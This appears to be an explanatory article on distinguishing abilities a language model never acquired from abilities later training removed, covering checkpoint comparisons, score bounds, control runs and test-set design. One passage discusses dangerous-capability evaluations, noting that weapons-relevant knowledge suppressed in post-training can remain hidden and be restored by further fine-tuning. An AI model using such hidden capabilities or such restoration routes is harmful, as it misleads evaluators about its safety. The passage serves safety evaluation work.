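# How to tell an ability a model never had from one that training removed

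## Why a test given only after training cannot show what was lost

Training gives a large language model its abilities, and further training can take some of them away. Each round of training changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on each other, so that the model does better on that round's examples. Nothing in the basic procedure protects what the model could do before, and researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. This loss makes a failed test hard to interpret. A model that cannot translate a line of Latin may never have learned any, or it may have translated Latin well until its developers trained it to write computer code, and the failed translation looks the same in both cases.

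The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training is the later work on that base model, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so a released model may have gone through several rounds of post-training.

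Developers can save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can later run the model as it was at that point. Each test item is a single question or task with a rule for marking the answer right or wrong. A checkpoint's score is the number or share of items it gets right.

### The four histories of an item

When the same item is given to a checkpoint from before the training under study and to one from after it, there are four possible outcomes. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) uses these outcomes to track the effects of further training across almost 30 combinations of model and training method. The last column gives the paper's terms.

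| Before | After | History of the item | Technical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | kept | retention |
| wrong | right | gained | backward transfer |
| right | wrong | lost | forgetting |
| wrong | wrong | missing | non-acquisition |

A test given only after training shows which questions the model gets wrong, but not which of those it could answer before training. A wrong answer could therefore mean that training removed the ability or that the model never had it.

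Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right after post-training and fails the other 300. The base model may have failed the same 300, in which case post-training removed nothing, or it may have passed them all, in which case post-training caused all 300 failures. The final score is 700 in both cases, and even the wrong answers can be worded identically. A longer test or a more careful grader would measure the failures more precisely but still wouldn't show which of them post-training caused.

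The same problem arises with real models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base models with their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output. Developers had post-trained the aligned versions to follow instructions and act safely. When asked to pick a random number, the aligned versions favoured 7, and in some states of games such as rock-paper-scissors they became almost fully predictable. The base models did consistently better. An evaluator who had only the aligned versions might well have concluded that language models never acquire this ability.

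An ability can also come and go within a single training run. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tested whether models that match pictures to text could pick the right description of, for example, a bird when the description left out the bird's name. They compared each run's best checkpoint on this test with the checkpoint they treated as the release, the one that was best at matching pictures to names. On datasets whose classes differed from those in the training set, the ability peaked before the release in 65 of 72 cases, and in 54 of those it then fell by more than half a percentage point. The falls were small, with medians between 1.2 and 1.7 points depending on the training method. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to exceed a later one by luck alone, so the 65 probably overstates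 how often the ability really declined. Still, some models had learned little of the ability while others had learned it and then lost some of it, and a low score at release could mean either.

A model's final weights cannot prove which examples it was trained on, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each step of training averages the corrections from a small batch of examples, and a different batch can give almost the same average. A developer can therefore take the log of a real run, replace every batch that contains a certain example with one that lacks it, and arrive at the same weights to within a small error. The finished model is then consistent with two logs, one with the example and one without. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) showed that, under an assumption that rules out degenerate data,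 a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of substituting for another in this way, so somebody has to engineer the match. That should reassure a developer who studies its own model, but it does less for an outsider who has reason to distrust the developer. Both results also concern individual training examples, and an ability may depend on a great many.

### What an earlier total adds

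Often somebody tested the earlier checkpoint but kept only the total score. Suppose the base model got 800 of 1,000 items right and the final model got 700 of the same items right. Post-training removed at least 100 correct answers, and it may have removed more, because each item the model gained cancels out one it lost. If the final model still fails all 200 items that the base model failed, it lost exactly 100. If it now gets all 200 right, only 500 of its 700 correct answers come from the base model's 800, so it lost 300. Any whole number between 100 and 300 is also possible.

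In general, let *b* be the share of items right before and *a* the share right after. The share lost, *L*, obeys

max(0, *b* − *a*) ≤ *L* ≤ min(*b*, 1 − *a*).

The lower limit is the fall in the score, or zero if the score did not fall. The upper limit holds because a model cannot lose more items than it got right before training, or more than it gets wrong afterward. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) proves both limits from the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how often two events can occur together given only the probability of each, and shows that no tighter limits exist. The loss equals the lower limit when the model gained no items or lost none, and the upper limit when no item was right both times or none was wrong both times.

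Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the same limits for people whom a change might hurt. If half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made one half start clicking and the other half stop. The data can't show which happened, because nobody can observe the same user under both designs at once. A saved checkpoint can be given the same test again, so it is much more useful than a record of its total score.

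The range shrinks to a single number only when one of the two totals is zero or perfect. Otherwise, a breakdown by subject can narrow it. Of the 1,000 items, for example, 500 might be arithmetic and 500 history. If the base model gets all of the arithmetic and 300 of the history right, and the final model gets 300 of the arithmetic and 400 of the history, the totals are still 800 and 700. But the loss in arithmetic must be exactly 200 and the loss in history is between 0 and 100, so the range for the whole test narrows from 100–300 to 200–300. Finding the actual number requires paired results, which compare both checkpoints' answers item by item.

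A model's total score can stay steady despite sizeable gains and losses on individual items. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) briefly trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open model, on medical questions and tested it before and after on four other sets of 512 items each. On average, the model lost 3.56% of the items and gained 3.61%, so its score rose by only 0.05 of a percentage point, which would look like no change to anyone comparing only the totals.

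The same thing occurs between public releases, which developers and users judge mostly by average accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that newer versions with better averages still failed items that their predecessors had got right. For example, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, when asked which animal is the loudest on Earth. Qwen3 answered with the howler monkey, although it was about four points more accurate on average across the study's tests. Users can learn from such a comparison what to expect from an upgrade, but it is weaker evidence about training. The Qwen3 model in the study has wider internal layers than the Qwen2.5 one, so it is not simply the same network trained further. Its answer therefore does not show that any training run removed the ability to give the expected one.

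### What "lost" and "missing" mean

A count of lost items does not show whether the ability is hidden or erased. A lost ability is hidden if the model still stores it but does not produce it under the test's conditions, and erased if nothing usable remains. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a loss that was probably hidden. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice in conversations that called for support, but adding one instruction not to advise unless asked restored the restraint.

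Calling an ability "missing" means that the model did not show it under a stated test, since nobody can try a model under every condition. The description of the test has to cover elicitation, which is the prompting, sampling or brief training that evaluators use to get a model to show what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that without this information, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration. Few publications meet that standard. In the paper's audit, 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off, a setting that can change the result a great deal.

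One wrong answer is weak evidence by itself. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that extracts the answer can each produce it. Harmon and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained heavily on code. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, a model would write the number instead of the letter that the format required. A strict grader marks that wrong, and if the earlier checkpoint had written the letter, the item is counted as forgotten even though the model may know the fact as well as before. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure of forgetting can include failures of elicitation.

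### What depends on the answer

A developer whose model fails 300 items has to decide what to change. If the items are missing, the model never had what it needs to answer them, and the obvious thing to try is more or better data on the subject. If they are lost, the earlier data were adequate and the later training needs to change. Some of those changes are easy to make. Cho and colleagues trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 examples of a new task at five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). The model kept 97% of the answers it had previously got right on other tasks at the lowest rate, but only 33% at the highest. Accuracy on the new task rose by twelve points at the lowest rate and fell by two at the highest. They also tried replay, which mixes examples of older tasks into the new training. With a larger model, replay turned an average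 loss of 4.3 points into a gain of 0.9 on tasks that the replayed examples did not cover. A developer who mistook lost items for missing ones might spend money on new data and then train at the same damaging rate.

The base model's results also determine which training stage to examine. If the base model already failed the items, pretraining and its data need examining. If it passed them, some part of post-training did the harm, and some parts do more harm than others. According to *CapTrack* (2026), direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, does comparatively little damage and can even restore part of what earlier instruction tuning removed. A developer who tests only the final model may therefore judge instruction tuning harmless. Nobody can test which training procedure caused a change without access to the training, so the GPT-5 study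 did not attribute the change in advice-giving to any particular one.

The distinction matters most when the ability is dangerous. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed every item in a test of knowledge useful for building weapons. The model may never have learned this knowledge because the developer filtered it out of the training data, or the base model may have had it and been taught in post-training to answer differently. Both models would score zero, but they are not equally safe if someone can train them further, as anyone can when the developer has published the weights. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", proposes a comparison with a model retrained without the data in question. If harmless fine-tuning brings the ability back in the treated model but not in the retrained one, the influence of those data was still present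 in the treated model. An attacker would have to teach the ability from the beginning to a model that never had it, but would only have to bring back a hidden one, and a zero on the final test does not show how little work that might take.

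## Choosing which checkpoints to keep and compare

To tell whether a model lost an ability or never had it, an evaluator needs an earlier checkpoint, and the conclusion can depend on which checkpoint they use. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights the previous phase produced. Many developers now add a phase called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, but the model usually trains on a smaller, more specialised body of text with a larger share of code, mathematics and instructions. If a model lost an ability during mid-training, an evaluator whose earliest checkpoint is from the start of post-training will wrongly conclude that the model never had it.

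A comparison can have many possible starting points. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The team pretrained the largest, which has about 375 billion parameters (weights), on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then mid-trained it in four stages on about 1.9 trillion more. Next it made five copies, trained each by reinforcement learning in a different domain, merged their weights into one model, and finished with two phases of supervised fine-tuning. At least a dozen checkpoints from the ends of these steps could serve as "before".

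Which earlier checkpoint to use depends on the training under study. An evaluator needs the checkpoint that reinforcement learning started from to find out whether reinforcement learning removed an ability, and the last checkpoint before post-training to find out whether post-training as a whole removed it.

The earlier checkpoint must also be an ancestor of the later one, and checkpoint names can be misleading. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, instruction-tuned and aligned checkpoints from seven model families. One family, InternLM2, has two pretrained releases, and the documentation shows that the instruction-tuned model came from the one without additional pretraining. An evaluator who compared it with the other release might report that instruction tuning had removed abilities the model never had.

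### Dating a loss

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that something changed, but not when. It can also miss changes altogether. The table shows one item at three checkpoints.

| Base model | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning | Verdict from first and last | Verdict from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | lost | lost in instruction tuning |
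| right | right | wrong | lost | lost in reinforcement learning |
| right | wrong | right | kept | lost, then regained |
| wrong | right | wrong | missing | gained, then lost |

The K2 Team's tests of its largest model show a loss that a later stage repaired. The team gave several checkpoints the same tasks in a computer terminal. The testing software required replies in a fixed format, rejected any it could not read, and prompted the model to try again. The model averaged 1.49 rejected replies per attempt at a task at the end of mid-training, 3.26 after reinforcement learning and merging, 0.96 after the first phase of fine-tuning, and 0.11 at release. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would miss the temporary decline in following the format. The share of tasks solved would not have revealed it either, because that share rose from 37.8% to 46.1% while rejections doubled.

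Comparing adjacent stages narrows a loss down to one stage, and checkpoints saved within that stage can narrow it further. If the model answers an item correctly at the first checkpoint and incorrectly at the last, the evaluator can test the middle one, keep the half in which the answer changes from right to wrong, and repeat. For a model with 68 saved checkpoints, this takes at most seven such tests to find two adjacent checkpoints where the answer goes from right to wrong. The search can miss other changes, since an answer may switch between right and wrong several times.

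### Answers that come and go

Reasoning training commonly causes models to get questions wrong that they previously answered correctly. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this in two experiments. The first compared 13 public reasoning models, all trained by other developers, with the models they were trained from. Each model answered every question once, always choosing the most likely next token. The questions came from two mathematics sets, OlympiadBench and MATH-500, and a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond. Averaged over the three sets, between 6.1% and 16.0% of the questions, depending on the model, were answered correctly before the reasoning training and incorrectly after it.

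Those percentages are shares of all the test questions, including the ones the starting model failed. The losses are larger as a share of the questions it got right. OpenR1-7B, for example, scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from its starting model's 42.5%, but failed some questions that the starting model had got right. Those questions made up 9.2% of the test, or more than a fifth of the starting model's correct answers.

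Li and colleagues call the starting models "base models", but all 13 reasoning models started from models that had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. The results therefore measure only what the last round of training removed. Any ability that earlier post-training had removed would count as missing from the start.

For the second experiment, the researchers themselves trained each of three Qwen2.5 models twice on 4,000 mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They saved eight checkpoints in each run and counted the questions that the model got right at some checkpoint but wrong at the last. Across the six runs and three test sets, these made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions, going by the paper's definition and tables. The abstract instead describes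 the percentages as shares of the final model's errors.

The highest figure, 56.1%, is weak evidence of forgetting. It comes from GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, and the final model in that run scored 25.3%, about what guessing would give. A model that guessed afresh at each of eight checkpoints would get 65% of the questions right at least once and then wrong at the last checkpoint, which is more than the observed share. The MATH-500 results are more informative because a model has to write out its own answer, which makes lucky guesses rare. There the share ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%, though the model may have been able to solve some of those questions only some of the time.

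In the same paper, Li and colleagues also tested the models with more attempts. They drew 64 answers to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over all eight checkpoints. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. Some earlier checkpoints could evidently solve problems that the final one failed many times in a row. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about six problems.

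Counting an item as once known if any checkpoint got it right biases the estimate of losses upward. Each additional checkpoint is another chance to get the item right by luck, so a model whose developer saves checkpoints more often will appear to have lost more. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the "before" checkpoint in advance and using the others to find when the losses happened.

### Abilities lost within pretraining

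Even the base model can be too late a starting point, because a model can lose an ability during pretraining. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "she" than to "he". By step 925 of 4,400, it did this on 94% of test items with new sentences. By step 3,500, its score had fallen to near zero, and it stayed there until the end of training.

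The model still correctly chose "he" after "Tom cried because", so it had not lost the whole construction. The training data had not changed either. "He" is more common than "she" in the web text, and the model's preference for the more common word gradually overrode the rule about names. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text on average, did not reveal the change. An evaluator with only the finished base model would have recorded the rule as missing, although the model had learned it and then lost it within a single training stage.

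The same rise and fall appeared in small models from Pythia, a public family with many saved checkpoints. The fall was deeper in smaller models and absent at 410 million parameters, which suggests that larger models keep this rule. They may still lose rarer rules in the same way, but the experiment did not test that. The base model is still the natural baseline for most questions about post-training, as long as evaluators take a failure there to mean only that the ability was absent at the end of pretraining.

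### From when to why

Comparing two checkpoints can show when an ability was lost, but not why. A training stage can change the data, the learning rate and the length of the texts at once, and its many additional training steps may do damage regardless of the data. The K2 Team thought its model's rejected replies increased because reinforcement learning did not train the model on the required format. That is plausible, but merging the five copies of the model could also have caused the increase, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

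To test a suspected cause, a developer can make a control run, which repeats the training with only the suspect element changed. If the suspect is a particular set of data, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the same checkpoint as the original run.
2. Train for the same number of steps, with the same learning rates and batch sizes, but replace the suspect data with an equal amount of neutral data. Simply deleting the data would shorten the run and so change two things at once.
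3. Repeat both the original and the control with several random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance elements.
4. Give every resulting model the same test.

If the control models keep the ability and the models trained on the suspect data lose it, that data caused the loss. If both groups lose it equally, the cause is something they share, such as the learning rate or the extra training steps.

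The number of seeds matters because two runs of the same procedure rarely end with the same score. If the data make no difference, a single original run will still score below a single control run half the time. The chance that every original scores below every control is 1 in 20 with three runs of each, and 1 in 252 with five.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a single-seed comparison of two fine-tuned models, one with mid-training and one without. Both received the same 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The model without mid-training fell from solving 46.1% of 89 terminal tasks in at least one of eight attempts to solving 39.3%, while the other stayed between 45% and 46%. The fall amounts to six tasks, and the paper does not conclude from it that mid-training increases what reinforcement learning can add.

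Li and Sreedhar made a much fuller set of control runs for the pronoun rule. In a collection of simple stories where the rule normally survives, they replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names at three different rates, changing nothing else. The rule was gone at the end of all three runs when they replaced every such "she", but it collapsed in none of the three when they replaced 43.7%. They discarded the result for the intermediate rate, under a criterion set beforehand, because the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of the three runs.

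A repeat of the experiment tested the choice between "a" and "an", this time at five rates. Average accuracy fell at every step, from 96% with the original text to zero when no example of "an" before a vowel remained, while accuracy on three unrelated groups of test items barely moved. Only one feature of the text differed between runs, so changing it must have caused the loss.

Knowing the cause did not enable Li and Sreedhar to fix the problem. They went back to the web text, on which the model had lost the pronoun rule, and added sentences that supported the rule, at up to three times the density found in the stories. No run both recovered the rule and passed their checks. A control run can therefore show a developer which data to leave out next time without showing how to repair the current model.

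All these runs started from random weights, which was practical because each took about half an hour on a single graphics processor. The final fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model took 8.6 days, so three runs of each kind would require five more runs, or 43 days on the same hardware. A developer can avoid most of that time by repeating only the training between the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the ability was lost, provided it kept them. It could also use a smaller model, but the Pythia results show that small models can lose things that larger ones keep.

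### Who has the checkpoints

Anyone with the weights of two checkpoints can test whether the model lost an ability in the training between them. A control run also requires the training data and code, which few developers publish. The K2 Team released the weights, data and code for its six models, with 380 checkpoints from every stage of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, with checkpoints from pretraining through reinforcement learning, the recipes for mixing the data, and the training code.

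OLMo, another open family, already supports this kind of detailed work. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints from three successive stages of OLMo 3 and 27 from Pythia's pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints of a single OLMo 2 model, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, so it can compare the two stages while the model's size and design stay the same. Other families offer fewer checkpoints, and *Coopshift* compares several of them using only one per stage. That is enough to identify the stage in which an ability disappeared, but not when in that stage it happened.

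Closed developers promise much less, and mostly about finished models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. That promise doesn't cover base models or intermediate checkpoints that were never deployed. Keeping a model's weights also doesn't mean that outsiders can use the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use that model after its retirement in January 2026, but the company has not committed to keeping other retired models available.

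In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's base models predict unseen text. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). This is a useful precedent for testing every base model in the same way. But an average can hide the loss of a single ability, and researchers can't use a recorded score to answer a new question about an old model.

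OpenAI would need the weights for that. In July 2026, campaigners asked it to promise at least not to delete the weights of GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn from ChatGPT in February. OpenAI had not responded by 11 October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026).

### What to save

A developer that wants to be able to date a loss later, and to test its cause, should keep at least the following:

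- the weights at the end of every stage, including each separately trained copy before a merge
- several sets of weights from within each stage, at steps chosen in advance and closer together early in pretraining, when abilities change fastest
- the optimizer state for a few checkpoints from which it might want to restart training
- the data in the order the model received them, with the code, settings and random seeds
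- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the template that marks the turns of a conversation, in the version that belongs to each checkpoint.

The optimizer, the part of the training program that computes how far to move each weight, uses running averages from earlier steps. A run restarted in the middle of a stage without those averages will not continue as the original did.

Weights normally take two bytes per parameter. The K2-Horizon model labeled "7B" has nine billion total parameters and takes up 18 gigabytes, while the largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two averages for each parameter, and training programs often keep a more precise copy of the weight. At four bytes each, these three values take 12 bytes per parameter. The table gives rough storage estimates, in terabytes, for 20 sets of weights and five optimizer states.

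| What to keep | 7B model | 375B model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sets of weights | 0.4 | 15 |
| 5 optimizer states | 0.5 | 23 |
| Total | 0.9 | 38 |

For comparison, the K2 Team's published training data take up 21.6 terabytes. A developer short of space can drop the optimizer states first, since finding when a model lost an ability requires only the weights. Checkpoints from some kinds of fine-tuning also take up much less space. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues saved eight checkpoints of a LoRA run by storing only the added weights, which are enough to reconstruct each version if the developer also keeps the original model.

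## Building the test set before training and keeping it fixed

An evaluator who doesn't have an earlier checkpoint's weights must rely on its old scores, and so can establish a loss only in areas that were tested at the time. For example, if nobody tested the base model's Latin, a later Latin score cannot show whether post-training damaged it.

Choosing the items before training matters even when the earlier checkpoint is saved and can be tested later. Suppose both the earlier and final models solve each physics question half the time. If an evaluator collects 100 questions that the final model failed and gives them to the earlier one, it will get about 50 right. Training will seem to have removed the ability to answer those 50, when the models are equally good and the final model was just unlucky on the questions chosen. A set fixed in advance also contains questions on which the earlier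 model was unlucky, so the luck tends to even out.

### Which areas to cover

Developers naturally test the abilities that training is meant to improve, but training may weaken others. *CapTrack* gives the example of Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, after further training on legal text. Its results on two popular tests, one of knowledge and one of following instructions, rose by less than 1%, but its results on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%.

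The paper sorts abilities and behaviour into three groups, which can serve as a checklist.

| Group | Areas | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do when prompted well | knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, robustness to changes of wording, subject or language | mathematics problems in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu |
| WILL: what the model does by default | answering or refusing, completeness, length and style | the average length of answers to open questions |
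| HOW: how reliably the model carries out a request | instructions, output formats, tools, long conversations, long texts, citations | mathematics problems whose answers must follow a fixed data format |

Most of the 13 earlier studies the paper lists tested factual knowledge. None tested tool use or whether a model sticks to what it agreed to earlier in a conversation.

An evaluator can compare the checklist with the new training data. Areas that the data leave out are at risk, such as other languages when every example is in English. So are habits that conflict with the examples. For example, if every sample answer is two sentences long, the model may stop writing longer ones. It also helps to include some areas with no obvious connection to the training, because predictions about what a model will lose are often wrong. Broad coverage doesn't require running every benchmark in full. *CapTrack*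 draws on 28 existing benchmarks but uses only part of the large ones, such as 1,000 of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and has about 19,300 test samples in total.

### What *CapTrack* found

The researchers started from seven released models of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical material in three ways: instruction tuning on 60,000 examples, direct preference optimisation on 126,000 preference pairs, and instruction tuning followed by preference optimisation. About half of the examples and 40% of the pairs came from the specialist field, and the rest were general. All changes are relative to the released model's result, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%.

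Instruction tuning and preference optimisation normally use different data and settings, so the researchers also compared them using the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. On average, results fell by 12.66% after instruction tuning and by 2.71% after preference optimisation.

The averages conceal large differences between families and areas. The table shows some of the changes after instruction tuning on legal material.

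| Area | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Completeness of answers | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Knowledge and basic skills fell less, by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, with most of the decline in mathematics and code. The largest fall in the CAN group was in multilingual tests, at 29.4% for Llama. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

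When preference optimisation followed instruction tuning, Llama's instruction-following fell by 1.7% instead of 13.5%, and its answers became 4.8% more complete than the original model's. Such a recovery may be superficial, according to the paper, since a model can cover more points by padding its answers. Used alone, preference optimisation lowered Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests by 7.1%.

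Many of the largest changes are in default behaviour and don't show that the model lost an ability. A model that now writes short answers may still write long ones on request. Some changes may even be improvements. In one test the researchers cut off the end of each prompt, which contained the question, and counted how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. Gemma's attempt rate fell by 54.9%, but refusing is often sensible when the question is missing.

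An evaluator can prepare to tell a changed default from a lost ability by writing test items in pairs. One item leaves the behaviour to the model ("Explain how a treaty is ratified") and the other explicitly requires it ("Explain in at least 500 words how a treaty is ratified"). If only the first result changes, the training altered a default. If the model also fails the second item, it may have lost the ability.

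Two features of the study limit what it can show about lost abilities. Its models had already been through post-training before the study began, like the reasoning models that Li and colleagues compared, so the results don't show earlier losses. Measuring changes relative to each model's starting score also makes strong models look more stable than weak ones, as the paper acknowledges. A drop of four percentage points is a 5% fall for a model that scored 80% and a 20% fall for one that scored 20%.

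### The prime numbers that GPT-4 forgot

When a test set is poorly balanced, a change in a model's default answer can look like a collapse in ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the result as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

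Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. They gave the same versions 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, and the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction.

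The March version's written reasoning had made its answers look better founded than they were. For 19,997, for example, it listed the possible prime factors up to 139 and, without doing any of the divisions, stated that none of them divided the number and concluded that it was prime.

Some arithmetic shows why a balanced set would have revealed the problem. Suppose a model answers "prime" for a share *p* of all numbers, whatever the number is. It then gets *p* of the primes right and 1 − *p* of the composites. On a set with equally many of each, its accuracy is

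(*p* + (1 − *p*)) / 2 = 1/2.

The table applies this to a model that guesses "prime" at the rates observed for GPT-4.

| Version | Share answered "prime" | Primes right | Composites right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| June | 2.4% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

The 95-point fall on primes disappears. By these figures, GPT-4 had never shown that it could recognise primes, so it had not lost that ability.

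Chen and colleagues also included composites in a revised version of the paper, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The results most likely disagree because the composites differed in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that nobody could recognise one by its last digit. Most composites in the same range are much easier, since about four in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that can spot those and otherwise guesses "prime" will do well on a balanced set of ordinary numbers but no better than chance if the composites are all hard ones. The March version may have had that limited ability, and the June version did not show it.

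The revised paper also tests GPT-4 on counting the "happy" numbers in a range, a task on which the March version clearly did more than guess. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With an instruction to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, accuracy was low both times, at 27.0% and 32.0%. The June version usually answered that there was one happy number. This counts as a loss by the definition used here, since the same test gave a much worse result. But the June version mostly skipped the reasoning, so the test does not show whether it could still have done that reasoning.

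Test sets for other subjects need the same balance. Half of the yes-or-no questions should have the answer yes, and multiple-choice tests should spread the correct answers evenly over the letters. The questions for each answer should include both easy and hard ones, so that evaluators can detect a shortcut when the model succeeds only on the easy ones. Evaluators should report the results for each answer separately, even if they later correct the total for guessing.

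### What to keep fixed

Once the items are chosen, everything else that can affect a score has to stay the same for both checkpoints:

- the items and the answer key
- the complete prompts, including general instructions and any worked examples, in the same order
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is), the maximum length of a reply and the number of attempts
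- the versions of the software that runs the model, the numerical precision, and any tools the model can use, with their time limits
- the rule that extracts the answer from the reply, and the treatment of replies that are cut off or crash
- the exact version of any model that grades the replies, with its own prompt and settings.

The prompts also have to work for both checkpoints, which is difficult when the earlier one is a base model that was never trained on conversations.

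Small details of how a test is run can change its results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the page for a benchmark of research-level mathematics, lists the exact version of every software library that models may use and limits each calculation to 30 seconds. On a faster computer, a model could finish a calculation that previously ran out of time. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a new version number even for an upgrade of the testing software, and another for the decision to accept runs in which up to 2% of samples fail.

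Using a model to grade answers is a particular risk, because if the grader changes between the two tests, its own change becomes part of the result. *CapTrack* used a model to grade 14 of its 52 measures and did not tell it which model had written a reply. When other models repeated the grading, the measured changes typically varied by only about one percentage point, so the choice of grader mattered little as long as the same one graded both tests. But the GPT-4 case shows that an online model can change a great deal under the same name. A dated version is safer, and a grader whose weights the evaluator holds is safer still.

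Fixed settings do not guarantee identical answers. Chen and colleagues asked the same version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, and between 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers differed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions. Running the earlier checkpoint twice before training likewise gives an estimate of how much its answers vary when the model has not changed.

A fixed scoring rule can still be wrong. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked for only computer code and submitted each reply unedited to an automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate on 50 easy problems fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the judge reject it. With the marks removed, the success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. The strict rule had correctly detected that GPT-4 no longer followed the instruction, but GPT-4's programming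 had improved. An evaluator who saves the full replies can apply both a strict and a lenient rule to each checkpoint and tell the two changes apart.

### Score the old checkpoint again after any change

Evaluators sometimes have to change a test because they find an error or old software stops working. They then need to score the earlier checkpoint again under the new conditions. They can regrade the saved replies if only the extraction rule or the grader changed, but they have to run the model again if the items, prompts, settings or software changed.

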